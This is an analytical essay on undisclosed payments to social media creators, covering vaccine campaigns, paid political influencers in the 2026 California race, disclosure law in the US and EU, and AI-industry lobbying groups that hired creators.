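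The more often quoted figure, $5.68 per extra vaccination, is an inference. Survey answers and vaccination rates had a correlation of 0.6 across US counties, so the researchers divided $3.41 by 0.6. This assumes that people whose answers shift because of an advert get vaccinated at the rate the county pattern implies, which the researchers could not confirm from their data. The figure also includes only the price of the adverts. In a Nigerian campaign that cost $54.70 per person vaccinated, advertising was 12% of the total, and *A Social Media Campaign to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination* estimates that the $5.68 would be about $48 with a similar cost structure. A vaccine lottery in Ohio cost roughly the same per extra vaccination, by the lower of two estimates.

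Neither study tested the same message with and without disclosure of who paid for it. Breza and colleagues ran every advert from a Facebook page made for the project, and they note that the results might depend on, among other things, how well known the organisation behind a message is. In 59 of their experiments, Athey and colleagues surveyed people on whether the advertiser was a trustworthy source on COVID-19, and found that the adverts had no average effect on the answers. Advertising openly does not seem to have helped or harmed health bodies' reputations much, but the comparison group saw no advert, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of disclosure.

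Both studies also tested Facebook adverts, which people may take differently from a post by someone they chose to follow. The evidence on creators is much weaker. Xomad's founder said that vaccination rates rose one to three days after its creators posted and fell when they stopped. Nobody assigned the posting dates at random, and the Delta variant was spreading that summer, which gave people another reason to get vaccinated. Verified credits Team Halo's content with making 18- to 24-year-olds 12% more likely to take the vaccine. That is hard to reconcile with Athey and colleagues, who found no significant average effect on willingness.

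Bonnevie, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Using social media influencers to increase knowledge and positive attitudes*, describe a flu vaccination campaign in which creators chose from vetted messages and wrote their own posts. The campaign kept the posts "intentionally unbranded" to match the look of the creators' pages, though an unbranded post can still carry #ad. The researchers surveyed regions with and without the campaign, so the study can't show what the lack of branding contributed.

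### Backlash, with and without labels

Kawar and Hadid drew criticism from followers despite Michigan's labels. Some wrote that the health department must be desperate if it was "hiring models to push the vaccine", and doubted that the two worked in medicine. Others said that the pair had broken their professional oath by taking money to talk about a vaccine. Kawar and Hadid answered that they would have recommended the vaccine without being paid. They lost some followers and gained others. Bustamante, in Guilford County, also lost followers, but far fewer than she had feared.

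In Britain the payment itself made national headlines, and reporters also criticised the missing labels. Comparing this campaign with labelled programmes gives only weak evidence that labels reduce criticism, because television stars with millions of followers attract more press than two bloggers with 70,000. The stars had also posted holiday photos that showed them ignoring social distancing, which would have embarrassed the campaign even if they had labelled their posts.

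Unpaid speakers drew hostility too. When Asher Williams, a Team Halo guide who is Black, made a video about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, commenters called her a traitor because of the company's history of marketing baby powder to Black mothers. The Sociable's *TikTok continues to be a propaganda arm of the United Nations* attacked the whole scheme and quoted the UN's communications chief, Melissa Fleming, as saying such messengers were "much more trusted than the United Nations". Fleming meant this as a reason to use them, but it is also why viewers would want to know that the UN was involved.

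Payment may put off some of the people these campaigns most wanted to reach. *COVID-19 Misinformation Through the Lens of Young Black and Latinx Michiganders* reports that focus groups strongly disapproved of vaccine lotteries, cash, celebrity promotion and what they saw as potential bribery from health professionals. Black women interviewed for *COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy Among Black Women in the US* also criticised financial incentives and celebrity adverts. Most of these complaints concern rewards for getting vaccinated, so they apply only loosely to creators' fees. Still, they are in tension with Colorado's reason for paying creators, which was that agencies too often ask diverse communities to do outreach for free.

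### Does a good cause excuse silence?

Few health officials would argue publicly for hiding payments, but the Michigan comments show how someone could. The label let opponents dismiss two clinicians without addressing what they said. If that puts some people off a vaccine, some of them will die, and the argument would be that disclosing a few hundred dollars doesn't justify those deaths.

At Athey and colleagues' figure of $5.68 per vaccination, $100,000 of adverts buys about 17,600 vaccinations. If a prominent label made the messages a fifth less persuasive, the campaign would lose about 3,500 vaccinations. That is a serious loss, but an agency could recover them by spending another $25,000, provided the extra adverts worked as well as the first ones. The one-fifth figure is invented, and experiments on sponsorship labels are a better guide to the real effect. An agency can usually make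 up for a less persuasive message by spending more, so saving lives doesn't have to depend on hiding who paid.

Trust is much harder to regain after people discover a hidden payment, and a public body is likely to be found out. Colorado's list became public under records laws within months, and Britain's total within half a year. The agency also needs the public to believe it about the next booster or disease. None of these programmes measured whether concealment hurt later campaigns, so this harm is plausible but unproven.

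Undisclosed payments would also harm people who took no money. When Williams answered her critics, she put "I don't work for J&J" on the screen. This denial reassures viewers only if they expect people who do take money to admit it.

The science can also change during a campaign. In the spring of 2021, US authorities paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and Xomad's platform helped creators change their messages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can social media influencers change vaccine skeptics’ minds?* (2021). A creator who had praised that vaccine a month earlier in a post clearly labelled as paid had passed on official advice that later changed, but one who had hidden the fee would have seemed to have praised it for the money.

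A disclosure label also does less harm when the evidence is good, because the message doesn't have to rely on the speaker's independence. Kawar and Hadid kept their label, and young women still wrote to them privately to ask whether the vaccine would affect their chances of getting pregnant.

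## Creators paid by political campaigns and causes

Health agencies labelled most of the posts they paid for, even where American law didn't require it. American political campaigns now hire the same kinds of creators, but the posts often carry no label, and federal law doesn't require one. California law requires labels and makes campaigns report payments in unusual detail, so the state's 2026 race for governor is the best-documented case of paid political speech by creators.

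### Tom Steyer's creators

Tom Steyer, a Democrat and former hedge fund manager, spent more than $215 million of his own money on a losing campaign. The campaign paid 17 creators at least $5,000 each, according to filings reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The largest sum, $400,000, went to Carlos Eduardo Espina, who lives in Texas and has more than 14 million TikTok followers. Semafor reported payments of $50,000 to the meme account Foos Gone Wild and $25,000 to the gossip page The Shade Room. On 15 May, The Shade Room asked its 28 million Instagram followers whether they backed Steyer's plan to block a media merger. It added a note to the post six days later.

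The campaign also bought posts in bulk. Its digital agency, Group Project Digital, advertised on SideShift, a marketplace where creators find paid work, and offered $10 a video with bonuses for high view counts. One of the creators the campaign paid was Jaz Roche, who promotes face soap and baby wagons and lists her location as Pennsylvania. LAist's *Can you trust that post about Tom Steyer?* counted 34 posts in ten days on accounts linked to her. One account described its owner as a "so-cal girlypop". The accounts had fewer than two dozen followers, and no video got more than 1,100 views.

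Paid posts can help a campaign even if few people watch them. The strategist Mike Madrid said the Steyer campaign was trying to "trip the algorithm" into treating its support as bigger than it was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Steyer campaign pays influencers. Their posts don't always make that clear* (2026). Adam Silver chairs California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's campaign finance laws. In Campaigns & Elections' *Q&A*, Silver described a related practice called trend simulation, in which agencies post thousands of clips at once so that a platform treats them as a real trend and promotes them for free. He was not aware of the commission having encountered it in politics before.

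Some of these creators pretended to be local voters. Steyer's campaign paid Paige Dunmeyer $1,320 for posting dozens of videos supporting him. Weeks later, on a different account, she complained about the cost of living "here in Michigan" and urged people to vote for a Senate candidate there. She then posted about Wisconsin on a third account. According to corporate records, she lives in Kansas City, Missouri. The FTC's honest-opinion rule would have forbidden her to invent an experience like that to sell a product, but it doesn't apply to endorsements of candidates.

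### What California's law required

The 2023 law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Government Code section 84513*, applies when a political committee pays someone to post online for or against a candidate or ballot measure. The creator must state legibly or audibly in the post that the committee paid them, and the committee must tell the creator about this duty. The law includes a model sentence that names the committee. Campaign employees can post on their own accounts without this statement if the only cost is their salary, unless posting there is their main job.

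A creator who broke the rule faced no fine or criminal charge. The commission could only warn them, then ask a court to order them to add the label. Going to court is slow and expensive, and people will probably have forgotten the video by the time the court rules. The commission could penalise a committee, but only for failing to notify the creator.

Two creators, Beatrice Gomberg and Kaitlyn Hennessy, noticed that the pro-Steyer videos used similar wording and filed complaints in May 2026. They supported Steyer's rival Xavier Becerra and said nobody was paying them. They had posed as another campaign and emailed the videos' creators offers of paid work, to get them to talk about working for Steyer. The commission opened an investigation into one video, for which the campaign had paid the creator Isaiah Washington $10,000. After the complaints, Roche and several others added labels, and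 the SideShift advert changed to offer $1,000 a month and mention disclosure.

Steyer's campaign called the complaints "baseless". Its spokesman said that its contracts with outside firms required disclosure and that it did not review posts in advance. Entergy made a similar argument about its contractors in New Orleans. If the campaign sent the notices, it had no further responsibility under California's law, even if posts lacked labels.

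The creator Maggie Reed disputes that the campaign told her about the rule. Davis Vanguard's *FPPC Complaint Targets Steyer Campaign over Undisclosed Influencer Payments* (2026) describes her complaint, which includes a $5,000 contract that required her to keep the payment confidential and, she says, did not mention the label. According to the Miami Herald, the campaign replied that it had paid to meet Reed and left it to her whether to post. That account is hard to reconcile with the campaign's filing, which listed the fee as "Digital Advertising". Reed later posted in support of Becerra, and Steyer's campaign accused Becerra's of secretly paying her to do so. Becerra's side denied it.

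The commission had not decided the case by 22 September 2026, nearly four months after the primary, according to California Political Review's *California tightens disclosure rules for influencers who post political ads* (2026). Even if the commission found against the creators, they could not be fined, because they posted under the old law.

California has since changed that law. A bill signed on 19 September makes the creator and the committee jointly liable for penalties if a label is missing, so the commission can collect the whole fine from either of them (CalMatters, *AB 1130*, 2026). Campaign reports must also identify payments for creators' posts. The change takes effect on 1 January 2027, and fines can reach $5,000 per violation (Austin, *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid*, Associated Press, 2026). One small creator told Austin that the cost of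 a lawyer alone would be very hard on people like him. Because campaigns can be fined when the creators they hire leave out a label, they will have a reason to check the posts themselves.

### Pay for work

Steyer's campaign said it paid creators for their time and work, as campaigns pay staff and consultants, and had never paid for an endorsement. Espina argued more narrowly, telling The New York Times that his posts needed no label because the campaign had hired him as a consultant on Latino issues, not to post. California's law gives him some support, since it covers a person whom a committee pays "to post content". However, the Times story, which the Miami Herald carried as *Political money is flowing to influencers. But from whom?*, found that the campaign's records described his first $100,000 as payment for "strategic advice and campaign surrogacy", and a surrogate's job is to speak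 in public for the candidate.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who has long campaigned against the influence of money in politics, told User Mag in response that if Steyer gave CBS $10 million and CBS then ran adverts for him, nobody would believe he had paid CBS but not for the adverts. The comparison works well for a creator who starts praising a candidate after being paid. It works less well for one who already supported the candidate, but viewers would still want to know about the fee.

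Hennessy, who filed the complaints, said in L.A. TACO's *Tom Steyer Paid Influencers Up To Six Figures For Undisclosed Political Ads* (2026) that the problem was "not that creators are being paid" but that they did not disclose it. Viewers know that a campaign pays its press secretary, but a stranger talking to a phone in her kitchen gives them no clue that she is being paid. Taylor Lorenz, the journalist who writes User Mag, goes further. She argues that campaigns are buying the trust of creators' audiences rather than their labour, and that this should be heavily regulated or even illegal.

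Some creators disclose that they are paid. Shaka Smith, who has more than 700,000 Instagram followers, began a video for Steyer with the words "This is an ad" and told Austin that only a few followers objected. Smith had been undecided until a trusted friend, whom the campaign had also paid to post, told him to look into Steyer. Creators on both sides of Proposition 40, a proposed California tax on billionaires, labelled paid posts. *Social media stars are getting paid to take sides* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that when Bartley Chavez, a mother, posted against the tax, one Instagram user called her a "sell out", while others agreed with Chavez. Leigh McGowan had supported the tax before its supporters paid her.

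Lessig also argues that hidden payments make it harder for unpaid people "to be heard credibly", since audiences come to suspect everyone. The 2026 campaigns supply some evidence for this. Opponents of the Texas congresswoman Jasmine Crockett accused creators who supported her of taking money, and nobody could establish which of them had. Becerra's supporters in California faced similar accusations, although people could at least check his campaign's filings.

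Selling endorsements can also come close to extortion. The Bulwark's *That Political Video You Just Liked Is Probably an Ad* quotes Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, as writing that some creators had told the campaign to pay them $5,000 or they would endorse its opponent.

### Chorus

Causes can also pay creators a regular income that isn't tied to particular posts. In August 2025 WIRED reported that Chorus, a nonprofit linked to a liberal influencer marketing agency, was offering creators up to $8,000 a month to join a programme to strengthen Democratic messaging. Chorus told creators that more than 90 people would take part, according to the passage quoted by National Review. The Daily Signal's *Left-Wing Dark Money Outfit Accused of Trying to Buy Social Media Influencers* names Chorus's founders as Stuart Perelmuter, a former congressional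 aide, and Brian Tyler Cohen, a YouTuber with more than 4.6 million subscribers.

The money came from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors publicly. Creators told WIRED that their contracts restricted some political content and that Chorus would drop them if they acknowledged being part of the programme. Cohen disputed the secrecy claim. *Chorus Drama* (2025), a commentator's notes on the dispute, also records the creator Allie O'Brien saying that members could speak about Chorus with written consent. If consent was necessary, though, the sponsor could still stop a creator from telling viewers about the money.

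The Sixteen Thirty Fund is the last organisation that the money for Chorus passed through, and the fund's donors remain private. The same notes call it silly to describe Chorus as funded by dark money, because everyone can see that the fund pays for it.

It's also unclear which videos a Chorus member should label. The FTC's material connection test would suggest a label on any video about Democratic politics but not on one about cooking. Election law didn't require a label on either kind of video.

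### Tenet Media and foreign money

In September 2024 US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with conspiring to launder money and to break the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Prosecutors alleged that the two had sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which reporters identified as Tenet Media. The company hired well-known right-wing commentators, including Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson. User Mag reported that one contract provided $400,000 a month, a $100,000 signing bonus and a performance bonus for four videos a week.

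Prosecutors did not charge the commentators, who said they were victims. The indictment alleged that the RT employees had invented a rich private investor to explain the money. The Los Angeles Times' *As influencers rise in politics, some call for tighter regulations on payments* describes the creators as "unwittingly" making pro-Russian content. Any label they had added would have named Tenet or the invented investor, so only the people hiding the source of the money could have told the audience about it.

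Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, people who do political or publicity work for a foreign client must register with the Justice Department, report their payments and put a conspicuous notice on the material they distribute. This duty is stronger than any in US election law because it combines a register with a label and covers issues as well as candidates. Only wilful violations are crimes, so it would be hard to convict a speaker whom the sponsor had deceived. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which reduced the risk of prosecution for creators who knowingly take foreign money to discuss policy.

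### The NewsGuard test

In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how many creators would hide a payment. Posing as an invented consulting firm, R&H Strategies, it emailed 60 US political influencers and offered them $750 to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate who matched their politics. It asked them not to disclose that the video was paid for, so that it would feel "organic".

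*Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 21 creators were interested and did not object to hiding the payment, five refused, and two asked questions about the condition. The other 32 apparently gave no clear answer. NewsGuard then interviewed 12 interested creators or their representatives by phone, and nine confirmed that they would post without disclosing the payment. Three of the nine were talent managers speaking for a creator, and one manager later denied having accepted anything. Nobody made a video or received money.

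NewsGuard's headline figure of 35% counts expressions of interest as agreement. Only 15% explicitly confirmed, though that share could have been higher if NewsGuard had reached all 21 interested creators by phone. Three-quarters of the 28 who answered were interested, but people who dislike such offers may be more likely to ignore them. NewsGuard chose the 60 creators itself, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for political creators in general. The test does show that a campaign could quickly find a creator willing to endorse it without disclosing the payment.

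It also shows that creators can misunderstand the rules. Heather Overstreet, a conservative influencer in Missouri, told the callers that they were "technically not allowed to do that" and cited state disclosure requirements, but state rules on paid political posts do not apply to congressional races. The offer would have broken TikTok's ban on paid political content, but not any federal law on labels.

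### Why federal election law requires no label

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires a disclaimer on online adverts that a campaign pays to place on someone else's website, app or advertising platform. This covers adverts that a campaign pays TikTok or Facebook to show. If the campaign instead pays a creator who posts to their own account, the FEC does not require a disclaimer on the post, because the campaign paid the creator and not the platform. The Federal Trade Commission does not police political messages.

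Agencies tell creators that they don't have to disclose who is paying them. In June 2026 a marketing agency, Activate HQ, offered Kendall Boyle, a TikToker in Michigan, money for videos about rising costs. She asked who was paying and learned that it was Majority Forward, a nonprofit linked to the Democrats' main Senate super PAC. The emails said that disclosure was "not required" and that her content would not mention the group. Majority Forward said that the emails described the Federal Election Commission's rules and that it had followed them.

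Republican-aligned campaigns have done the same. In March the pro-Trump influencer Jessica Reed Kraus shared a senator's criticism of a New York Times reporter and added "#PaidPartnership". Dozens of popular accounts made similar posts, but only hers had a label. She deleted it within hours, after someone texted her urging her to. She said she couldn't remember who had sent the message or approached her about the work, and the senator's spokesperson denied that he or his campaign had paid for the posts.

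Federal campaigns must report their spending, but they don't have to say how their contractors spent the money. California requires campaigns to report payments to subcontractors, so reporters could follow one fee from Steyer's campaign to Group Project, then to the company Gutsy Media, the talent agency UnderCurrent and the creator Josh Greene. In a federal race, the campaign could have reported only the payment to Group Project. The descriptions of direct payments can also be misleading. Chuck Park, a congressional candidate in New York, listed $300 for Greene as "staff salary", although Park said Greene had never worked for the campaign.

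The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, petitioned the FEC in October 2025 to require disclaimers on paid creators' posts. The commission had not acted by May 2026. By August 2026 it had gone more than a year without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to make rules.

In Congress, Representative Mark Takano and Senator Adam Schiff, both California Democrats, introduced House and Senate versions of a bill to require the label. Schiff's bill had not received a vote by early August. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has a separate bill that would make influencers disclose paid political speech (Tani, 2026, *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*). Takano conceded that campaigns could obscure payments by routing them through layers of vendors. His bill applies to people paid by a candidate or political committee, so it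 would probably not cover a nonprofit that pays for messages about an issue, such as the groups that now hire creators to talk about AI.

Texas requires creators to disclose payments of more than $100 for posts supporting a candidate. Reporters disagree on how many states have such rules. Austin counted two, California and Texas, and The New York Times counted four.

### The European Union's rule covers issues

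The EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages by or for political actors such as parties and candidates, and paid messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or "a legislative or regulatory process". It therefore covers some issue messages that American election law does not. A paid video urging viewers to support a bill before the European Parliament would need a label, but one that only explained a danger might not, depending on factors such as its content, sponsor, timing and purpose. The regulation does not cover political opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

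The label must say that the message is a political advert, name the sponsor and any organisation that ultimately controls it, and identify the election or law concerned. It must link to a longer notice giving the amounts spent and stating whether the money came from public or private sources and from inside or outside the EU. That would tell viewers more than California's model sentence does, but a nonprofit with a hundred donors and an independent board could comply without naming any of its donors, because none of them controls it. Fines can reach 6% of a sponsor's annual income or budget.

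Meta and Google both stopped selling political advertising in the EU before the rule took full effect, and blamed its requirements. Meta's ban included adverts on social issues. Charities that had used those adverts openly now have fewer ways to reach people, which may make paying creators more attractive.

### The constitutional argument over anonymity

An American law like the EU's would face a challenge under the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court has protected anonymity several times. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the state demanded the civil rights organisation's membership list. The Court unanimously ruled against the state, because members whose names had previously become known had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against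 a school tax. The majority reasoned that freedom of speech covers an author's decision to stay anonymous, just as it covers the choice of what to leave out of the text.

In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court extended the protection to large donors. California had required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors, supposedly in confidence, to help detect fraud. The state rarely used the lists to start investigations and had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three for all charities, not only those whose donors could show a risk of harassment. It held that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to an important government interest.

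The main precedent for disclosure is Citizens United v. FEC (2010), better known for allowing companies to spend unlimited sums on elections. The Court also voted eight to one to uphold disclaimers and donor reporting for adverts promoting a film critical of Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate. It said such rules "do not prevent anyone from speaking" and help voters decide how much weight to give different speakers. The Court refused to limit disclosure to adverts that explicitly tell people how to vote, but left room for exemptions where donors can show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals.

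The two lines of cases conflict less than they seem to. Alabama wanted a list of a persecuted group's members, and California collected thousands of donors' names that it hardly used. The disclosure rules upheld in Citizens United gave the public specific information about who was paying for adverts shortly before an election. McIntyre wrote and paid for her own leaflets. A paid creator's name and face are already public, so a label exposes only the sponsor. A rule requiring a "paid for by" label with the sponsor's name is therefore much easier to defend than one requiring a list of donors.

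Courts have also accepted donor lists for election-related spending. On 30 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Arizona's Voters Right to Know Act against a challenge by Americans for Prosperity. Mondaq's *Compliance Notes* explains that groups spending at least $50,000 on media in statewide races, or $25,000 in others, must name donors who gave more than $5,000. The act requires the money to be traced through intermediaries to its original source, which nobody could do with Chorus. Donors can opt out of having their money spent on campaign media, and the majority called the burden "modest". The dissenting judge objected that the law could tie people to political activity they had not known about or meant to support.

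Disclosure rules are hardest to defend for paid messages about a danger or a policy when no vote is near. The Supreme Court protected McIntyre's leaflets, which concerned an issue and not a candidate. Supporters of a label would answer that viewers need to know who is paying whether or not an election is coming. Opponents would say that Citizens United upheld disclosure because it helps voters choose, and that without an election the state has no comparable reason to interfere with speech. I think a narrow rule that required only the sponsor's name, and only above a spending threshold, would have a fair chance in court, but the Supreme Court has not decided a case on creators' paid issue videos.

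## Creators paid by the AI industry's political groups

Technology investors and executives have funded several political groups that campaign against strict AI regulation. The groups' spending on candidates falls under election law, but American disclosure rules barely cover their spending on policy messages. For those messages, they have used lifestyle creators and a purchased list of supporters. At least one group has probably also paid conservative commentators on X.

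### Where the groups get their money

Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. They include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Together they had given at least $50 million by early 2026, according to *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. In May 2026, *Propaganda dostała filtr beauty*, in the Polish technology magazine Chip.pl, put the super PAC's budget at about $140 million. The Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway gave to affiliated super PACs that back Republicans or Democrats.

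Build American AI, like the fund behind Chorus, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit and can keep its donors private. Lorenz and Johnston report in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* that it filed incorporation papers in Nevada in July 2025 and began campaigning publicly that October. Leading the Future's filings show that it had given the nonprofit $500,000 by the end of 2025. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* says Build American AI "almost certainly" has other donors, though the article mainly criticizes secrecy on the AI safety side and credits Leading the Future with naming all its donors.

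The nonprofit's spending also suggests that it had more money than that first gift. By early March 2026 it had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on one set of adverts, and it also had to pay creators that spring. Either Leading the Future gave it more in 2026 or someone else did.

Innovation Council Action is another nonprofit that doesn't publish its donors' names, and less is known about it than about Build American AI. Model Republic links it to David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI. Creators promoted articles by the nonprofit's senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel.

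Spending on candidates is much easier to follow than payments to creators. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' election money, found that AI super PACs spent roughly $6 million opposing Alex Bores, a Democrat in a New York race, and about $3.5 million supporting him. The supporting money came from a group backed by the AI company Anthropic. The public can't look up how much Build American AI paid creators in the same year.

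### The lifestyle videos

The marketing agency SM4 ran Build American AI's creator campaign in two stages, according to Chip.pl. In the first stage, lifestyle creators, many of them mothers, described how AI helped with their daily chores. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes a creator who stood outdoors in front of an American flag and said the country should keep its lead. Melissa Strahle's post was part of the first stage. Its caption originally identified it as an ad but didn't name the advertiser.

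The second stage was about China. The agencies that offered $5,000 per TikTok video suggested that creators bring up AI while cooking or looking after their children. The sample lines included worries about children's data and about losing jobs to China, and ended with support for "Team USA". The Insider reported that journalists learned of the campaign from someone who worked at SM4 and from several creators who had received offers. Some creators declined because they disliked the emphasis on China or didn't want to make their lifestyle content political.

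The fee is high compared with the roughly $380 that Michigan's health department paid per vaccination post, although creators with larger audiences charge more. Even so, a hundred such videos would cost $500,000, less than 0.4% of Leading the Future's reported budget.

Some posts had no label, and the labels rarely named the sponsor. If the videos had been selling a product, FTC guidance would have called for the sponsor's name, because viewers could not have guessed it. TikTok's ban on paid political content may have discouraged creators from naming the sponsor, since a post marked only "ad" looks like a product promotion.

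People who favour rapid American development defend the campaign's message, arguing that competition with China is real and that losing it would hurt the economy and national security. Some of the creators probably agreed before they were paid. None of this is a reason to leave out the sponsor's name, and a viewer who shares the worry about China might still want to know that AI investors were paying to spread it.

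OpenAI and Palantir denied funding the two groups, and OpenAI said it had no corporate ties to either. The donor records are consistent with these denials, since the Brockmans gave as individuals and Palantir's link to the network is through a co-founder. Perplexity itself is listed as a donor. Reporters could not get a comment from Perplexity or Andreessen Horowitz.

Most viewers would ask whether people who stand to gain from light regulation are paying for the video, and the denials answer a narrower question. Brockman runs OpenAI together with its chief executive, and it's hard to think of an AI law that would help the company and hurt him. But a company can't stop its president from making political donations, and other people at OpenAI may disagree with Brockman's. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* noted in November that OpenAI had recently distanced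 itself from the super PAC.

OpenAI and Leading the Future have also distanced themselves from an AI-generated news site that had ties to a public relations firm. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) acknowledges that they may be telling the truth, but objects that a chain of super PACs, think tanks and agencies lets funders claim ignorance of what is done with their money. Entergy made the same claim about its hired crowd in New Orleans, and testing it required a council with the power to demand emails.

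### Half a million "grassroots" supporters

Build American AI has promoted itself with a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Leading the Future later told the news outlet Punchbowl that the number was close to a million. Using Google's and Meta's public advertising data, Transformer found that the adverts used to collect sign-ups had cost $500,000 to $600,000 and received 10 to 12 million views by early March 2026.

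That works out to $1.00 to $1.20 a name if the adverts produced the whole list. In that case, one person signed up for every 20 to 24 views, which would be an unusually high rate for online advertising, so some of the names may have come from elsewhere. Either way, the price is low compared with the quote from Entergy's public relations firm of at least $6 for each petition signature.

Many of the people on the list seem to be real, unlike the broadband industry's fake commenters, and they gave their details to a group whose adverts they had seen, so it is hard to call the list astroturfing in the strict sense. It is less clear what they agreed to. Some adverts asked them to help the American AI industry "beat China". Others could have attracted people who want AI regulated, such as one saying that "Congress must act now" and another backing a "national standard". Build American AI has not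 said what the standard should contain, and its template letter to legislators says "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". Several other adverts more openly opposed "state-by-state AI rules".

Disclosure to the people signing up would therefore not fix much, since they could already see who was asking. Members of Congress are the ones who lack information. A legislator who hears that 500,000 constituents and their neighbours support an AI policy would judge the number differently after learning that each name cost about a dollar and seeing the advert used to collect the names.

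Build American AI's list is probably modelled on Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase set up before the 2024 election. Stand With Crypto graded candidates on crypto policy, organised local chapters and took supporters to the Capitol at least four times. Few of its members became active organisers, but its list let the industry talk about "crypto voters" when critics wanted to talk about a few rich donors. Even reporters who doubted that such voters existed had to mention the group's numbers. Chris Lehane, often credited as the architect of that strategy, is now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he was involved in Build American AI's list.

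Brad Carson called the list "vaporware". He isn't a neutral judge, because he co-leads Public First Action, a rival group that campaigns against "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic. But his claim can be tested, because if the supporters care about the issue, a fair number of them should write or call when Build American AI asks them to. Build American AI and Leading the Future didn't address Transformer's questions about the campaign.

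### Matching posts about a chip bill

The other documented cases concern conservative commentators on X. On 15 January 2026, the day after Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, about a dozen accounts began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would let Congress review exports of advanced chips to hostile countries, much as it reviews arms sales. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compared the posts. Seven made some version of the claim that the bill would "strip" Trump of power, and two contained the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two had the same typo, "Al" with a lowercase L in place of "AI", which is easy to copy but hard to type by accident.

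One post said that "degenerate Democrats" had sponsored the bill. A Republican, Brian Mast, had introduced it, and all its cosponsors were Republicans.

The article says it doesn't prove payment. Several of the accounts appeared to have joined earlier campaigns by Influenceable, the firm that a journalist accused of buying the soda posts in 2025, but people who know each other could have shared talking points for free. Laura Loomer, one of the posters, has strongly denied taking money for her posts. A report by the Daily Caller News Foundation also found no direct evidence of a paid campaign.

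Matching text is good evidence that posts share a source, but poor evidence that anyone was paid to publish them. The shared source matters more to a reader judging the bill, because it means the dozen posts should carry about as much weight as one, whether or not anyone paid for them.

### How the Midas Project traced the links

In November 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that publishes Model Republic, reported on a campaign that had left better evidence. Philip Dowdell, who wrote the report, had noticed that shortened links in many X posts took an unusual route. They sent readers almost instantly through a site called mycreator.studio, with a code for the creator and the campaign, before opening the promoted article. This meant a third party was counting the visitors, which websites often do themselves.

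Many of the links led to web addresses that listed "urban_legend", the name of a marketing firm, as the visitor's source, and none listed another source without also listing Urban Legend. A creator who had confirmed working under contract for the firm had used links that went through the same site. Cybernews reported that a new redirect domain appeared after the Midas Project took its findings to the firm, and that the creators' new links ran through it the next day. This timing suggests that the firm was connected to the links.

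The evidence of payment comes from Urban Legend's web app. An archived copy of its code from December 2023 contains the contract terms, under which creators "will be paid fees for Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations that the firm can track. One influencer, Kaya Jones, had posted more than a hundred of the links and publicly invited others to become paid influencers through the firm.

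Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with these links, most of them unrelated to AI. TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* adds that the investigation found about 6,000 more with other identifiable campaign links. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI, each promoting a different page, and over 80 creators took part in them. Creators who promoted the chip sales had about 14 million followers in total, though many people will follow more than one of them.

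Most of the posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them, though Model Republic's report doesn't give an exact share. It describes one post that was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI.

Paying creators by the click gives them their own reason to omit an ad label, because they earn less if the label puts viewers off. A creator on a flat fee of $5,000 earns the same either way.

Some of the linked articles were probably paid for too. Trending Politics, a conservative site, had filed four of its five linked articles as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells "native editorial advertisements", ran an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours of publication. A reader could therefore have gone from an unlabelled advert on X to an article that looked like independent confirmation.

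### Who paid Urban Legend

The links identify the creator, the marketing firm and the promoted page, but not the client. Only the labelled post names a client, Build American AI, which very probably paid for that campaign. The evidence that Innovation Council Action paid for any of the campaigns is weaker. Several promoted articles by Schachtel, whom the group employs, so it is an obvious candidate, but another organisation could have liked the articles enough to promote them.

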